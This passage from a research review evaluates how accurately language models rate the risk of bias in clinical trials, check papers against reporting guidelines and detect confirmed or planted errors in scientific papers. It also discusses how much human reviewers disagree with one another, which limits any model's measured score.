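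The most informative tests keep all three categories, draw on many reviews and use ratings by people outside the research team. By that standard, the tests by Pitre and colleagues and by Eisele-Metzger and colleagues deserve more weight than the small tests with high accuracy. κ for RoB 2 was around 0.2 in both. Human reviewers also disagree with each other a good deal on RoB 2, which limits how high any model could score.

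### Other study designs

Researchers have tested models less on studies other than randomised trials. Leucuța, Urda-Cîmpean and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on ten studies of medical tests. QUADAS-2, the standard tool for assessing such studies, includes questions such as whether the people who read the new test already knew the patient's diagnosis. The models answered 73% of the questions correctly on average, from 67% for Gemini to about three-quarters for Grok. Leucuța and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, a stricter standard than most. One recurring mistake was to reverse the direction of blinding. If a paper stated that the people who made the final diagnosis did not know the new test's result, a model might wrongly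 infer that the people who read the new test did not know the diagnosis.

ROBINS-I is the usual tool for non-randomised studies of treatments. It requires a reviewer to consider what besides the treatment might explain a difference between the groups. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues report that Hasan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ROBINS-I and found a κ of 0.13 for agreement with human reviewers on the overall rating.

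*Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports much better figures. ChatGPT-4o, Moonshot-v1-128k and DeepSeek-V3 rated 30 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and their ratings were correct about 81% to 83% of the time. Xia and colleagues used a simpler checklist and scored two categories. Their three experts also finalized the reference standard after comparing the models' ratings with Cochrane's and discussing the differences, so the models' answers may have influenced the standard used to score them.

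The choice of statistic can matter as much for observational studies as for trials. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* tested GPT-5-mini on 128 observational studies of industrial chemicals, using relevant passages that people had already found. The model's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 64.5% of the time, with a κ of 0.20 and an AC2 of 0.88. The more useful comparison is with individual human raters, who matched the same reference 87.5% to 91.4% of the time.

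### Newer models

The best evidence of progress comes from a test of older and newer models on the same trials. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models* (Nagao and Kawakita, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 180 trials from systematic reviews in a leading obstetrics journal. Each model received the full papers and a single prompt containing the complete RoB 2 algorithm, and each was run three times. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so at least the ChatGPT-5 runs are later than the other tests.

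| Model | Agreement on the overall RoB 2 rating |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 60–62% (κ 0.36–0.40) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% |

Nagao and Kawakita found that ChatGPT-5 agreed with reviewers at least 15 percentage points more often than ChatGPT-4o did. Both models rated the same trials with the same prompt, so the design of the test is unlikely to explain the difference. ChatGPT-5 was also highly consistent from one run to the next. It agreed with reviewers on 80% of ratings for missing data and 76% for both randomisation and measurement of the outcome. For selection of the reported result, all three models agreed with reviewers on only 47% to 51% of ratings, probably because they could not check trial registers. All the trials came from one field, so the figures may not apply to others.

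Published comparisons lag behind the release of new models. Lai, Lin and Liu finished their tests in February 2025 and published the results in September 2026. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT o3, which Nyrhi and colleagues had already used in spring 2025. A limited search in October 2026 found no published comparison for any model released since mid-2026.

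Some reviewers have started using newer models before such tests have been done. The systematic review *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Microsoft Copilot for first-pass RoB 2 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 then reconciled the four sets of ratings before people reviewed them. The researchers did not calculate how closely the four sets agreed.

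## Are human ratings a fair standard?

When a model's rating differs from a published one, either may be wrong. Trained reviewers who apply RoB 2 to the same trial often reach different answers, so part of the difference between model and published ratings comes from inconsistency among human reviewers.

### How often reviewers disagree

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters independently assess one outcome from each of 70 randomly chosen trials. Agreement on the overall rating, measured with a version of κ for more than two raters, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). Pitre and colleagues found the same κ value between ChatGPT-4 and Cochrane's reviewers, on different trials.

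The raters agreed best on randomisation, with a κ of 0.45. Agreement was lower on selection of the reported result (0.30) and missing data (0.22), and it was little better than chance on deviations from the intended treatment when they rated the effect of assignment (0.04). Minozzi and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the raters' poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter, the tool's new terminology and the wording of its signalling questions.

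Written guidance can help raters agree. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up study by Minozzi, κ rose from 0.11 to 0.42 after the raters received a document on how to apply RoB 2 in their particular review. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the starting value as −0.15 and adds that the 0.42 comes from only the last 11 trials.

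D'Souza and colleagues wrote such a document for their own review of remote therapies for alcohol and drug problems. They reasoned that people who drop out of these trials have probably relapsed. If a trial's researchers counted every missing person as relapsed, the team accepted that the missing data had not biased the result, which allows a low-risk rating. The team did not accept this if the researchers had instead filled the gaps with statistical estimates (multiple imputation). D'Souza and colleagues stress that the rule suits their review and that no general rule exists. A model given only the official RoB 2 instructions doesn't have such local rules, so its ratings will be marked wrong wherever they don't match them.

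Agreement within a team can be much higher than agreement between teams. In the systematic review *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport*, two raters using RoB 2 reached a κ of 0.91. In *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024) compared different review teams' ROBINS-I ratings of the same 171 non-randomised studies. The teams gave the same overall rating 63% of the time, for a κ of 0.40. Most of these ratings were probably already a consensus between two reviewers, which should have removed individual reviewers' mistakes.

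Gandhi and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers 61% of the time when Hasan and colleagues tested it on ROBINS-I. That is close to the 63% agreement between review teams, but GPT-4's κ was only 0.13, so chance could explain much more of its agreement than of theirs.

Teams using Cochrane's older tool could disagree sharply. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, external reviewers rated physical therapy trials without seeing Cochrane's ratings, and their overall ratings agreed with Cochrane's barely more than expected by chance (κ = 0.02). Cochrane's reviewers had rated 66 trials high risk, while the external reviewers rated 31 high risk. In *Inconsistencies in risk of bias scores*, only five of 38 studies received the same overall rating in every review that included them, and another five were each rated low, moderate and high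 risk in different reviews. Part of this inconsistency arose because some reviews used different tools.

Published ratings can also break RoB 2's rules. D'Souza and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 267 non-Cochrane reviews, in which 82% of the teams had rated whole trials, although RoB 2 requires a rating for each result. They also mistakenly state that domain 2 cannot be low risk if the people delivering a treatment knew who was receiving it, but the flowchart allows a low rating if no deviations arose because of the trial. Tests that use such reviews as their standard score models against these mistakes.

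Reliability studies of GRADE give somewhat better results. According to a summary in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, agreement on the overall grade in Cochrane reviews is probably between fair and substantial. Reviewers are most consistent on imprecision and risk of bias, and indirectness requires the most judgement.

*An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA* (Battain, Lamiani and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 13 people graded evidence from four network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once. Agreement was mostly moderate to substantial, from 0.49 with GRADE to 0.73 with CINeMA, a partly automated alternative. It was only slight when they applied CINeMA to a large, complex network. All 13 had taken the same course, which probably made their ratings more similar. Some still called GRADE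 subjective.

### Two human groups and a model on the same 50 trials

Gandhi and colleagues tested how much people disagreed with each other and with a model when rating the same trials. They randomly chose 50 meta-analyses that used RoB 2, then one trial from each. The first set of ratings came from the published meta-analyses. A panel of three of the researchers produced the second set, rating every trial without seeing the first set and settling their differences by discussion. ChatGPT o3 produced the third set in April and May 2025.

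The panel looked up trial register entries where they existed. ChatGPT o3 received the full paper and could browse the web, but it was prompted to rely strictly on reported information, without extrapolating.

| | Panel and original authors | ChatGPT o3 and panel | ChatGPT o3 and original authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process (weighted κ) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
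| Missing outcome data | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Overall rating | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Median of the six values | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Same overall rating | 54% | 46% | 36% |

The model appears slightly closer to the panel than the original authors were when judged by the median, but the original authors appear closer on the overall rating. The confidence intervals are wide (0.00 to 0.43 for the model and the panel, 0.15 to 0.55 for the two human groups), so 50 trials are too few to show which is closer. Before their discussions, the panel's own members gave the same overall rating only 70% of the time, with a κ of 0.56.

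The panel rated 11 trials high risk. ChatGPT o3 and the original authors each flagged five of those, but ChatGPT o3 also flagged 12 trials that the panel had not rated high risk, while the original authors flagged only one.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the original authors were lenient because sounder trials make a review's conclusions stronger. They did not test this explanation, and the panel may have been strict instead. They use the panel as their main standard because its members worked independently of the reviews, but acknowledge that its ratings are not the truth.

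### What a noisy standard does to a test

Suppose 50 of 100 trials are truly at high risk of bias and 50 are not. Reviewers rate 80% of each group correctly and make their mistakes at random, so they miss 10 high-risk trials and wrongly flag 10 others. Researchers then use these ratings as the reference standard.

A perfect rater would disagree with the standard on those 20 trials and score 80%. A model that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', would agree with them on 74% of trials, made up of 72% where both are right (0.9 × 0.8) and 2% where both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2).

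| True accuracy | Agreement with the standard | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.24 |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 0 |

Under this standard, no rater can expect to score above 80% without sharing the reviewers' mistakes. Differences between models also shrink, because ten extra points of true accuracy add only six points of agreement with the reviewers. In a test of 100 trials, a model with 80% accuracy would outscore one with 90% about one time in ten, compared with about one time in fifty under a perfect standard.

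The 80% row also applies to a second team of reviewers who are as good as the first. The two teams would reach a κ of only 0.36 with each other, while a perfect rater would reach 0.60 with either. A model can therefore agree with one human team more closely than a second human team does.

Noise in the reference ratings lowers everyone's score, so a model should be compared with independent people scored against the same ratings. Gandhi and colleagues' panel scored 54% against the original authors' ratings, and ChatGPT o3 scored 36%. Huang, Lai and colleagues' three reviewers matched Cochrane's overall rating on 85% of 20 trials rated for the effect of assignment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched it on 57.5%, and always answering "some concerns" would have matched it on 60%. Neither the reviewers nor Claude had the protocols.

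Both samples are small and both models are now old. ChatGPT-5 reached a κ of 0.36 to 0.40 in Nagao and Kawakita's test, about the same as the two human groups in Gandhi and colleagues' test. But the two tests used different trials, and Nagao and Kawakita's figures do not include a second human group, so these results don't show whether ChatGPT-5 has caught up with people.

### Why noise does not explain over-flagging

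Random mistakes go in both directions, so they would not explain why a model rates many more trials high risk than people do. In the invented example, the reviewers call 50 trials high risk, which is the correct number, although 10 of those 50 are not high risk.

Trials that two independent groups rated the same way are a fairer test of a model. When the two teams in the example agree on a rating, that rating is right 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68), so a good model should score much better on those trials. Gandhi and colleagues published all their ratings trial by trial, and their two human groups agreed on 27 of the 50.

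| Rating by both human groups | Trials | ChatGPT o3: low | ChatGPT o3: some concerns | ChatGPT o3: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Some concerns | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

ChatGPT o3 matched the agreed rating on 13 of these 27 trials (48%), barely better than its 46% agreement with the panel on all 50. Twelve of its 14 misses were too harsh. On trials that both groups had rated low risk, any miss had to be too harsh. On the ten trials rated "some concerns", it could have missed in either direction, but all five misses were ratings of high risk.

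The prompt, rather than the model, may have caused ChatGPT o3's harsh ratings. It told the model not to extrapolate, which rules out inferences that RoB 2 permits. Gandhi and colleagues think this instruction was the main cause and may also have stopped the model from searching for protocols. Nyrhi and colleagues also found over-flagging, but both teams had adapted their prompts from the same earlier paper by Lai, Ge and colleagues, so their results are not fully independent evidence about how models behave under other instructions.

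People also differ systematically in how strictly they rate studies. Gandhi and colleagues scored low risk as 0, some concerns as 1 and high risk as 2. The original authors' overall ratings averaged 0.36 points below the panel's, a statistically significant difference. ChatGPT o3's averaged 0.18 points above the panel's, which was not significant. Comparing ratings can show that one group is stricter than another, but not which group's strictness is right.

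### Would a simpler tool help?

If RoB 2 is too hard for people to apply consistently, a simpler tool might give a better standard. A panel of methodologists published one, ROBUST-RCT, in March 2025. Each of its six core items has two steps, and the second step is a judgement on a four-point scale from definitely low to definitely high risk.

Vidor and colleagues tested it on nine drug trials, which gave 54 judgements for each rater. Three medical students rated the trials independently and then reached a consensus. Before that, their agreement was κ = 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.68). The researchers ran four models on 30 and 31 May 2025 and compared each with the students' consensus, using Gwet's AC2.

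| Model | AC2 with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.46 |

Vidor and colleagues compare the students' 0.49 with the 0.16 that Minozzi and colleagues found for RoB 2. That comparison favours ROBUST-RCT, because the 0.49 is for single items and the 0.16 is for an overall rating, in which disagreements from every domain accumulate. Other teams have also done better with RoB 2. Gandhi and colleagues' panel reached 0.56 on the overall rating, and Huang, Lai and colleagues report a reliability of 0.57 for their reviewers on the effect of assignment. Nine trials are also too few to show that ROBUST-RCT, the simpler tool, is more reliable.

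The AC2 values also don't mean that the models agreed with the students better than the students agreed with each other. According to *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, the basic version of Gwet's coefficient is typically 0.10 to 0.20 higher than κ for the same ratings. AC2 also gives partial credit for near misses, which the students' κ did not.

Even with this tool, DeepSeek-R1 gave significantly harsher ratings than the students did. Vidor and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost information from tables and figures when it converted each paper to plain text.

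Vidor and colleagues point out that a tool can also be reliable without being good at detecting bias. A checklist that asked only whether a paper contains the word "randomised" would produce almost perfect agreement among people and models, but it would catch hardly any flawed trials. Some of RoB 2's least reliable questions are about things that matter, such as whether people left a trial because of how they felt.

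### Published ratings in the training data

A model may have seen the published ratings in training, a problem known as leakage. Leakage would normally raise the model's agreement with those ratings, so it casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones.

Gandhi and colleagues argue that ChatGPT o3 was not reproducing memorised ratings, because its agreement with the original authors' ratings was low (κ = 0.14). This rules out copying all of them, but the model could still have memorised a few. The panel's ratings are better evidence against memorisation. They did not exist before the study, and ChatGPT o3 agreed with them more closely than with the published ratings, whereas leakage would have produced the opposite.

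A model that can search the web during a test could also find the published review and read its ratings. Gandhi and colleagues had no access to the model's browsing logs. Vidor and colleagues largely avoided the problem of memorised ratings because ROBUST-RCT was only two months old and nobody had yet used it on their nine trials, though the training data may still have included ratings of those trials made with older tools. A safer test would use new ratings that the researchers keep private until the models have finished, with browsing switched off or logged.

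### Other standards

Expert consensus is the easiest way to reduce noise. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A perfect rater's κ would then rise from 0.60 against a single reviewer to 0.79 against the majority. The gain disappears if all three reviewers share a mistaken assumption. Saadi and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice, because consensus ratings from different teams still disagreed more than a third of the time. A panel drawn from several teams would be a stronger standard than three colleagues who have agreed on their own rules.

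Researchers can avoid relying on ratings by planting an error in a sound paper and checking whether a model finds it, as they have in tests of how well models criticise papers. The correct answer is then certain, at least for that error. But planted errors tend to be definite mistakes, such as an analysis that does not fit the study's design. Researchers cannot easily use this method to test how well a model judges whether missing patients probably biased a result, because nobody knows the correct answer.

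A third standard is whether trials rated high risk report exaggerated effects. Researchers test this in meta-epidemiological studies, where they take many meta-analyses and, within each one, compare the results of high-risk and low-risk trials of the same treatment. Jelena Savović, one of RoB 2's developers, has led large studies of this kind, in which trials with inadequate or unclear randomisation reported somewhat larger benefits on average.

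The same method could compare a model with human reviewers. Suppose both rate the same few hundred trials. If the trials the model rates high risk overstate benefits by 15% and those the reviewers rate high risk overstate them by 5%, the model is better at finding bias, even if its κ with the reviewers is low. A model that rates too many trials high risk would probably do badly, because the sound trials in its high-risk group would lower the average overstatement.

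Gandhi et al. and Vidor et al. scored their models only against human ratings. A meta-epidemiological test would need far more trials than either team used, because flawed trials exaggerate effects only modestly on average and individual results vary widely. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the flaws from other reasons small trials tend to report larger effects, such as disappointing results going unpublished. Even then, the test could show only whether a rater's judgements are right on average, not whether any single trial deserved its rating.

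## Can models find flaws that no checklist names?

Language models can find real errors without a list of what to look for. In tests from 2026, the best general systems found about 70% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers. But few researchers have counted how many of a model's other criticisms are wrong. Models also often miss what a paper leaves out, even when they have a checklist of what it should include.

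### Checking whether a paper reports what it should

Checking a paper's reporting should be easier than open-ended criticism, because a guideline lists everything the paper should contain. CONSORT is the main guideline for reports of randomised trials, and PRISMA is the main one for systematic reviews.

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 150 trial reports. Two methodologists judged each report against 37 CONSORT items, and a third settled their disagreements. The methodologists found an average of nearly six omissions per report. The paper describes the models as current in early 2024, but they include GPT-5, so at least some of the tests must have been run in August 2025 or later.

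The models were good at recognising reported items but bad at recognising missing ones. He and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of real omissions that a model flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are right). The score is high only if both are high. GPT-5 mini had the best F1 for missing items, 0.385, while GPT-4o scored 0.166. If GPT-5 mini's recall and precision were equal, it would find about two of a report's six omissions and raise three or four false alarms. Across all three possible answers (reported, not reported, not applicable), the best κ was 0.28.

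Models often took a description of how the researchers generated the random sequence as proof that they had also hidden the allocations, which is a separate item. They tended to answer "not applicable" when a paper did not mention, for example, any changes to the trial's methods. He et al. count that as an omission, though a trial with no changes arguably has nothing to report. The prompt may have made the models look more lenient than they are, because they had to list only the missing and inapplicable items, and any item they overlooked counted as "reported".

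Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* by requiring a yes or no for every item. In tests run between September and November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max checked 120 rehabilitation reviews with a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%.

A "positive" in this study is an item that the review does report, so specificity is the share of omissions that the model flagged. A specificity of 49.3% therefore means that the model missed about half of the omissions, not that half of its flags were false.

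A typical review in this set reported about 33 of 53 items and omitted 20. The table shows what a user could expect from Qwen3-Max on such a review, and from GPT-5 if it matched its sensitivity (77.2%) and specificity (85.7%) on ten emergency medicine reviews.

| | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions flagged | 10 | 17 |
| Omissions passed as reported | 10 | 3 |
| False alarms | 2 | 8 |

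Qwen3-Max flags 12 items as missing and is right about ten of them, but another ten are missing among the 41 items it passes. The user can find those only by checking all 41, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save. GPT-5 gives the user 25 flagged items to check but leaves only three omissions undetected. Kataoka and colleagues suggest Qwen3 and other high-sensitivity models for a first screen, to avoid missing items, but GPT-5 would be the better choice for an editor who wants to find omissions.

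Qwen3-Max answered "yes, the paper reports this" for all 92 reviews that had not described how they tabulated or displayed their results, and for 27 of the 28 that had not explained how they assessed risk of bias. In many risk-of-bias tests, models made the opposite error and flagged too many problems. One possible reason for the difference is that a loosely related passage is enough to support a "yes", whereas a low-risk rating requires the model to find nothing wrong.

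### A flaw that passes every item

A paper can satisfy every item on these lists and still reach the wrong conclusion. In an invented trial, researchers randomly assign 300 people with arthritis to a new painkiller or to 10 mg a day of the standard drug, which doctors normally prescribe at 40 mg. People on the new drug report less pain, and the paper concludes that it works better.

The trial soundly tests whether the new drug beats a quarter of the usual dose of the old one, but its conclusion is about the usual dose, which it never tested. The paper states both doses, as CONSORT requires. The researchers hid the allocation, nobody knew who was taking which drug, every participant finished the trial, and the analysis followed a preregistered plan, so all five RoB 2 domains are at low risk of bias. A reviewer using GRADE could rate the evidence down for indirectness, but only after noticing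 that the conclusion is about a different dose.

To notice this flaw, a reader needs to know the usual dose, which the paper doesn't mention, and ask whether the comparison was fair. A model's critique might instead list a small sample, a short follow-up and patients from only one country. Those criticisms could all be true, but they would also apply to thousands of other trials and wouldn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

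### Papers with confirmed errors

The most realistic tests use mistakes that researchers made by accident and later admitted. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 such errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Ten models received the text and images of each paper and had to list every error they could find.

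OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the confirmed errors, but only 6.1% of its flags, or about one in 16, matched a confirmed error. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the errors, and no other model found more than 6%. The models were also inconsistent across attempts. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once.

The true precision may be higher. Son and colleagues counted every flag that did not match a confirmed error as false, although a published paper can contain unreported errors. They argue, based on case studies with experts, that such errors were rare.

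SPOT also contains few of the flaws that matter most when appraising a trial. Of its 91 errors, 37 are faulty equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated images. Only four concern statistical reporting, and only two concern experimental set-up.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Google researchers Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) have since reported much higher scores on part of SPOT. Their system divides a paper into segments and allots more computing to the difficult ones. Separate agents review each segment with access to the whole paper, and a final agent merges their reports. Of 29 mathematical errors in 26 papers, a single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%), and the full system found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, the single prompt accepted a false claim, while the full system constructed a counterexample to the main theorem.

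The jump from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates the progress. Google's test left out duplicated images and other kinds of error, and its scoring accepted any logically equivalent description of the mistake. In the original test, o3 had already found 62.6% of the mathematical errors at least once in four attempts. Google's system also searches the web, where notices about these errors are public, so it may have found some of the answers there.

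Jayaram and colleagues don't report the number of false alarms alongside these scores, though they explain why it matters. If a model raises ten issues per run and each run has a 10% chance of including a critical one, someone would have to read about 100 issues across ten runs to find one real error.

### Planted errors

The first tests with planted errors were small. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 computer science papers and that models found seven of the errors. In *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024), models gave overclaiming papers lower scores but often overlooked technical errors.

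Later researchers used language models to plant errors on a larger scale. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025), in *FLAWS*, built 713 test cases, each pairing a paper with an error that undermines one of its key claims. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, used a similar method to test the review system they had built for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The system works through a paper in five stages, can run code and search the literature, and then criticises and revises its own draft review. It found 63.9% of 783 planted errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It found 75% of the errors in how researchers had evaluated their method, but only 45% of the errors about the significance of the work.

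*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best result came from OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. It found 71.6% of the errors in 24 papers with GPT-5.5 and 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. With just a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8%. Reviewer3, a commercial product that lists only a few high-priority problems, found 26.5%.

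OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of the planted errors in experimental design and analysis, such as reversing cause and effect, but only 47% of small changes to equations. The first figure is more relevant to appraisal. However, a language model wrote the planted errors, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these may resemble the mistakes that models notice most easily. When they checked 40 of the errors by hand, they judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous.

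For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, covering statistics, measurement, causal claims and how far the findings generalise. Models caught the first set so easily that Litvak wrote harder ones, often by deleting information. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors in the final set and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52. These were the newest models in any of the tests. All the systems together found 93. Litvak checked only some of the errors and scores by hand, so small differences between systems mean little.

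The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans and reported every measure they took. Without those statements, a reader should ask whether the researchers had tried several measures and reported only the ones that worked, but no system flagged this possibility. A checklist with an item on registration would at least have prompted the question, so open-ended criticism does not replace a checklist.

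| Test | Errors | Best system | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 confirmed, several fields | o3, April 2025 version | 21.1% | 94% of flags matched no confirmed error |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 confirmed, mathematical | Google's tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | Not given |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted, AI papers | AAAI-26 system | 63.9% | Not given |
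| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, 24 papers in eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | Not measured |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5, June 2026 | 71% | Not measured |

Litvak's data suggest that a user would have to read many comments for each error found. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. The other 440 or so comments could be real flaws in the original papers, trivial points or mistakes, and nobody has checked which. Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer errors but made only 227 comments. Systems that found more errors generally commented more, so part of GPT-5.5's lead may come from flagging possible problems more readily. A user who combined all eleven systems that Litvak lists would have about 3,600 comments to read, or about 360 per paper, though many are presumably duplicates.

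### Fabricated and untrustworthy trials

Some trials did not happen as their papers describe, or rest on invented data. RoB 2 does little to detect them, because someone who fabricates a trial can also describe perfect randomisation. *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on 27 suspect trials that appeared in 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. In another project it cites, Cochrane reviewers applied an integrity checklist and removed a quarter of the trials, and a third of the reviews then needed new findings.

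INSPECT-SR, which Cochrane endorses, is a set of 21 checks for this purpose in four groups:

- notices that appeared after publication, such as retractions;
- the conduct, governance and transparency of the trial;
- the text and figures, including copied passages and manipulated images;
- the results, mainly the numbers and statistics.

The last group can expose an impossible number. If 28 patients each give a whole-number pain score, the scores must add up to a whole number. A total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46 and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. Ordinary software can do this calculation once a person or a model has found the right figures in the paper.

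Markovic and colleagues built INSPECT-AI, which automates four of the 21 checks. It looks for a retraction of the paper, other warnings about it, problems with other studies by the same team, and late or missing registration. Gemini 2.0 Flash only extracts details such as dates and registration numbers, which fixed rules then compare with trial registers and retraction databases. The tool therefore tests how well a model extracts information, not whether it can recognise invented data.

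People who used the tool in late 2025 accepted its suggested answer in 86.4% of 514 cases. They saw the suggestion before giving their own answer, which probably raised that figure. Markovic and colleagues suspect that some users accepted suggestions about retractions without looking at the publisher's website. In one case, the tool flagged an author because a computer engineer with the same name had a retracted paper.

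Agreement was lowest on registration, at 74%. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other most on this check, giving the same answer in only 8 of the 18 cases where more than one assessed the same paper. In INSPECT-AI, people still do the harder INSPECT-SR checks, on images and on the plausibility of results. Other researchers have used GPT-4o to automate part of a different integrity checklist, TRACT.

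### Generic criticism or real errors?

Early comparisons with human peer reviewers suggested that models write generic criticism. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) describes model-written reviews as usually superficial and not specific to the paper under review. They were more likely than human reviews to request experiments outside the paper's scope. They contained fewer inexpert statements, mainly because they avoided saying anything specific enough to be wrong.

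If criticism were still that generic, strong and weak papers would get about the same amount of it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on pairs of AI conference papers in which one paper had done much better in citations, awards or review scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. However, the papers were from 2021 and 2022, so GPT-5.5 may have recognised the famous ones from its training data.

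Authors' own reports are better evidence. Google offered its tool to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences, STOC in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026. The tool, which used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reviewed more than 4,700 submissions before the deadlines. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said that it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, 11.6% of 124 authors said the same, and one of them described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months".

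Authors know their own work and have little reason to admit to errors that aren't there. Those who benefited may have been more likely to answer the survey. But even if nobody else found anything, the roughly 270 reports would amount to about 6% of all submissions, assuming each concerned a different paper. The survey also suggests that false alarms were common, since only 55.8% of the STOC authors and 64.8% of the ICML authors thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

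In autumn 2025, the AAAI-26 conference gave all 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled model-written review alongside at least two human ones. Authors and committee members then rated both kinds of review on a five-point scale, in 5,834 responses. The model-written reviews scored 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

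Of the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the model had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, and nobody verified the criticisms behind them. Authors viewed the model more favourably than committee members did, perhaps partly because its reviews included no score or recommendation to reject.

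People and models also tend to criticise different things. When Nguyen and colleagues compared reviews of 70 papers, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about qualities of the whole paper, such as novelty. Models wrote 68% of the comments about experiments and evaluation. Finding the flaw in the painkiller trial takes both kinds of attention, because one detail, the dose, undermines the whole comparison.

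Nguyen and colleagues collected some evidence on false alarms by offering OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.6 on a public website. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, 407 in favour and 283 against. A language model then sorted the comments that were voted down by the likely reason for the vote. It classed 109 as false, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable demands for detail, together 29% of the comments that received a vote. Because users voted on so few comments, the share among all comments could be quite different.

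Models now offer more than generic criticism, as they have found many specific errors that authors had missed and later confirmed. But these errors come in long lists alongside trivial and mistaken objections, and someone who understands the paper has to sort them. This is harder for systematic reviewers than for authors. An author can often see quickly whether a proof has a gap, while a reviewer appraising someone else's trial may need the protocol, or a reply from the researchers, to check an objection. Nearly all of these tests also used papers in computer science, mathematics or psychology, so they provide little evidence about how many of a model's objections to a clinical trial would be right.

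## Can models judge the strength of a whole body of evidence?

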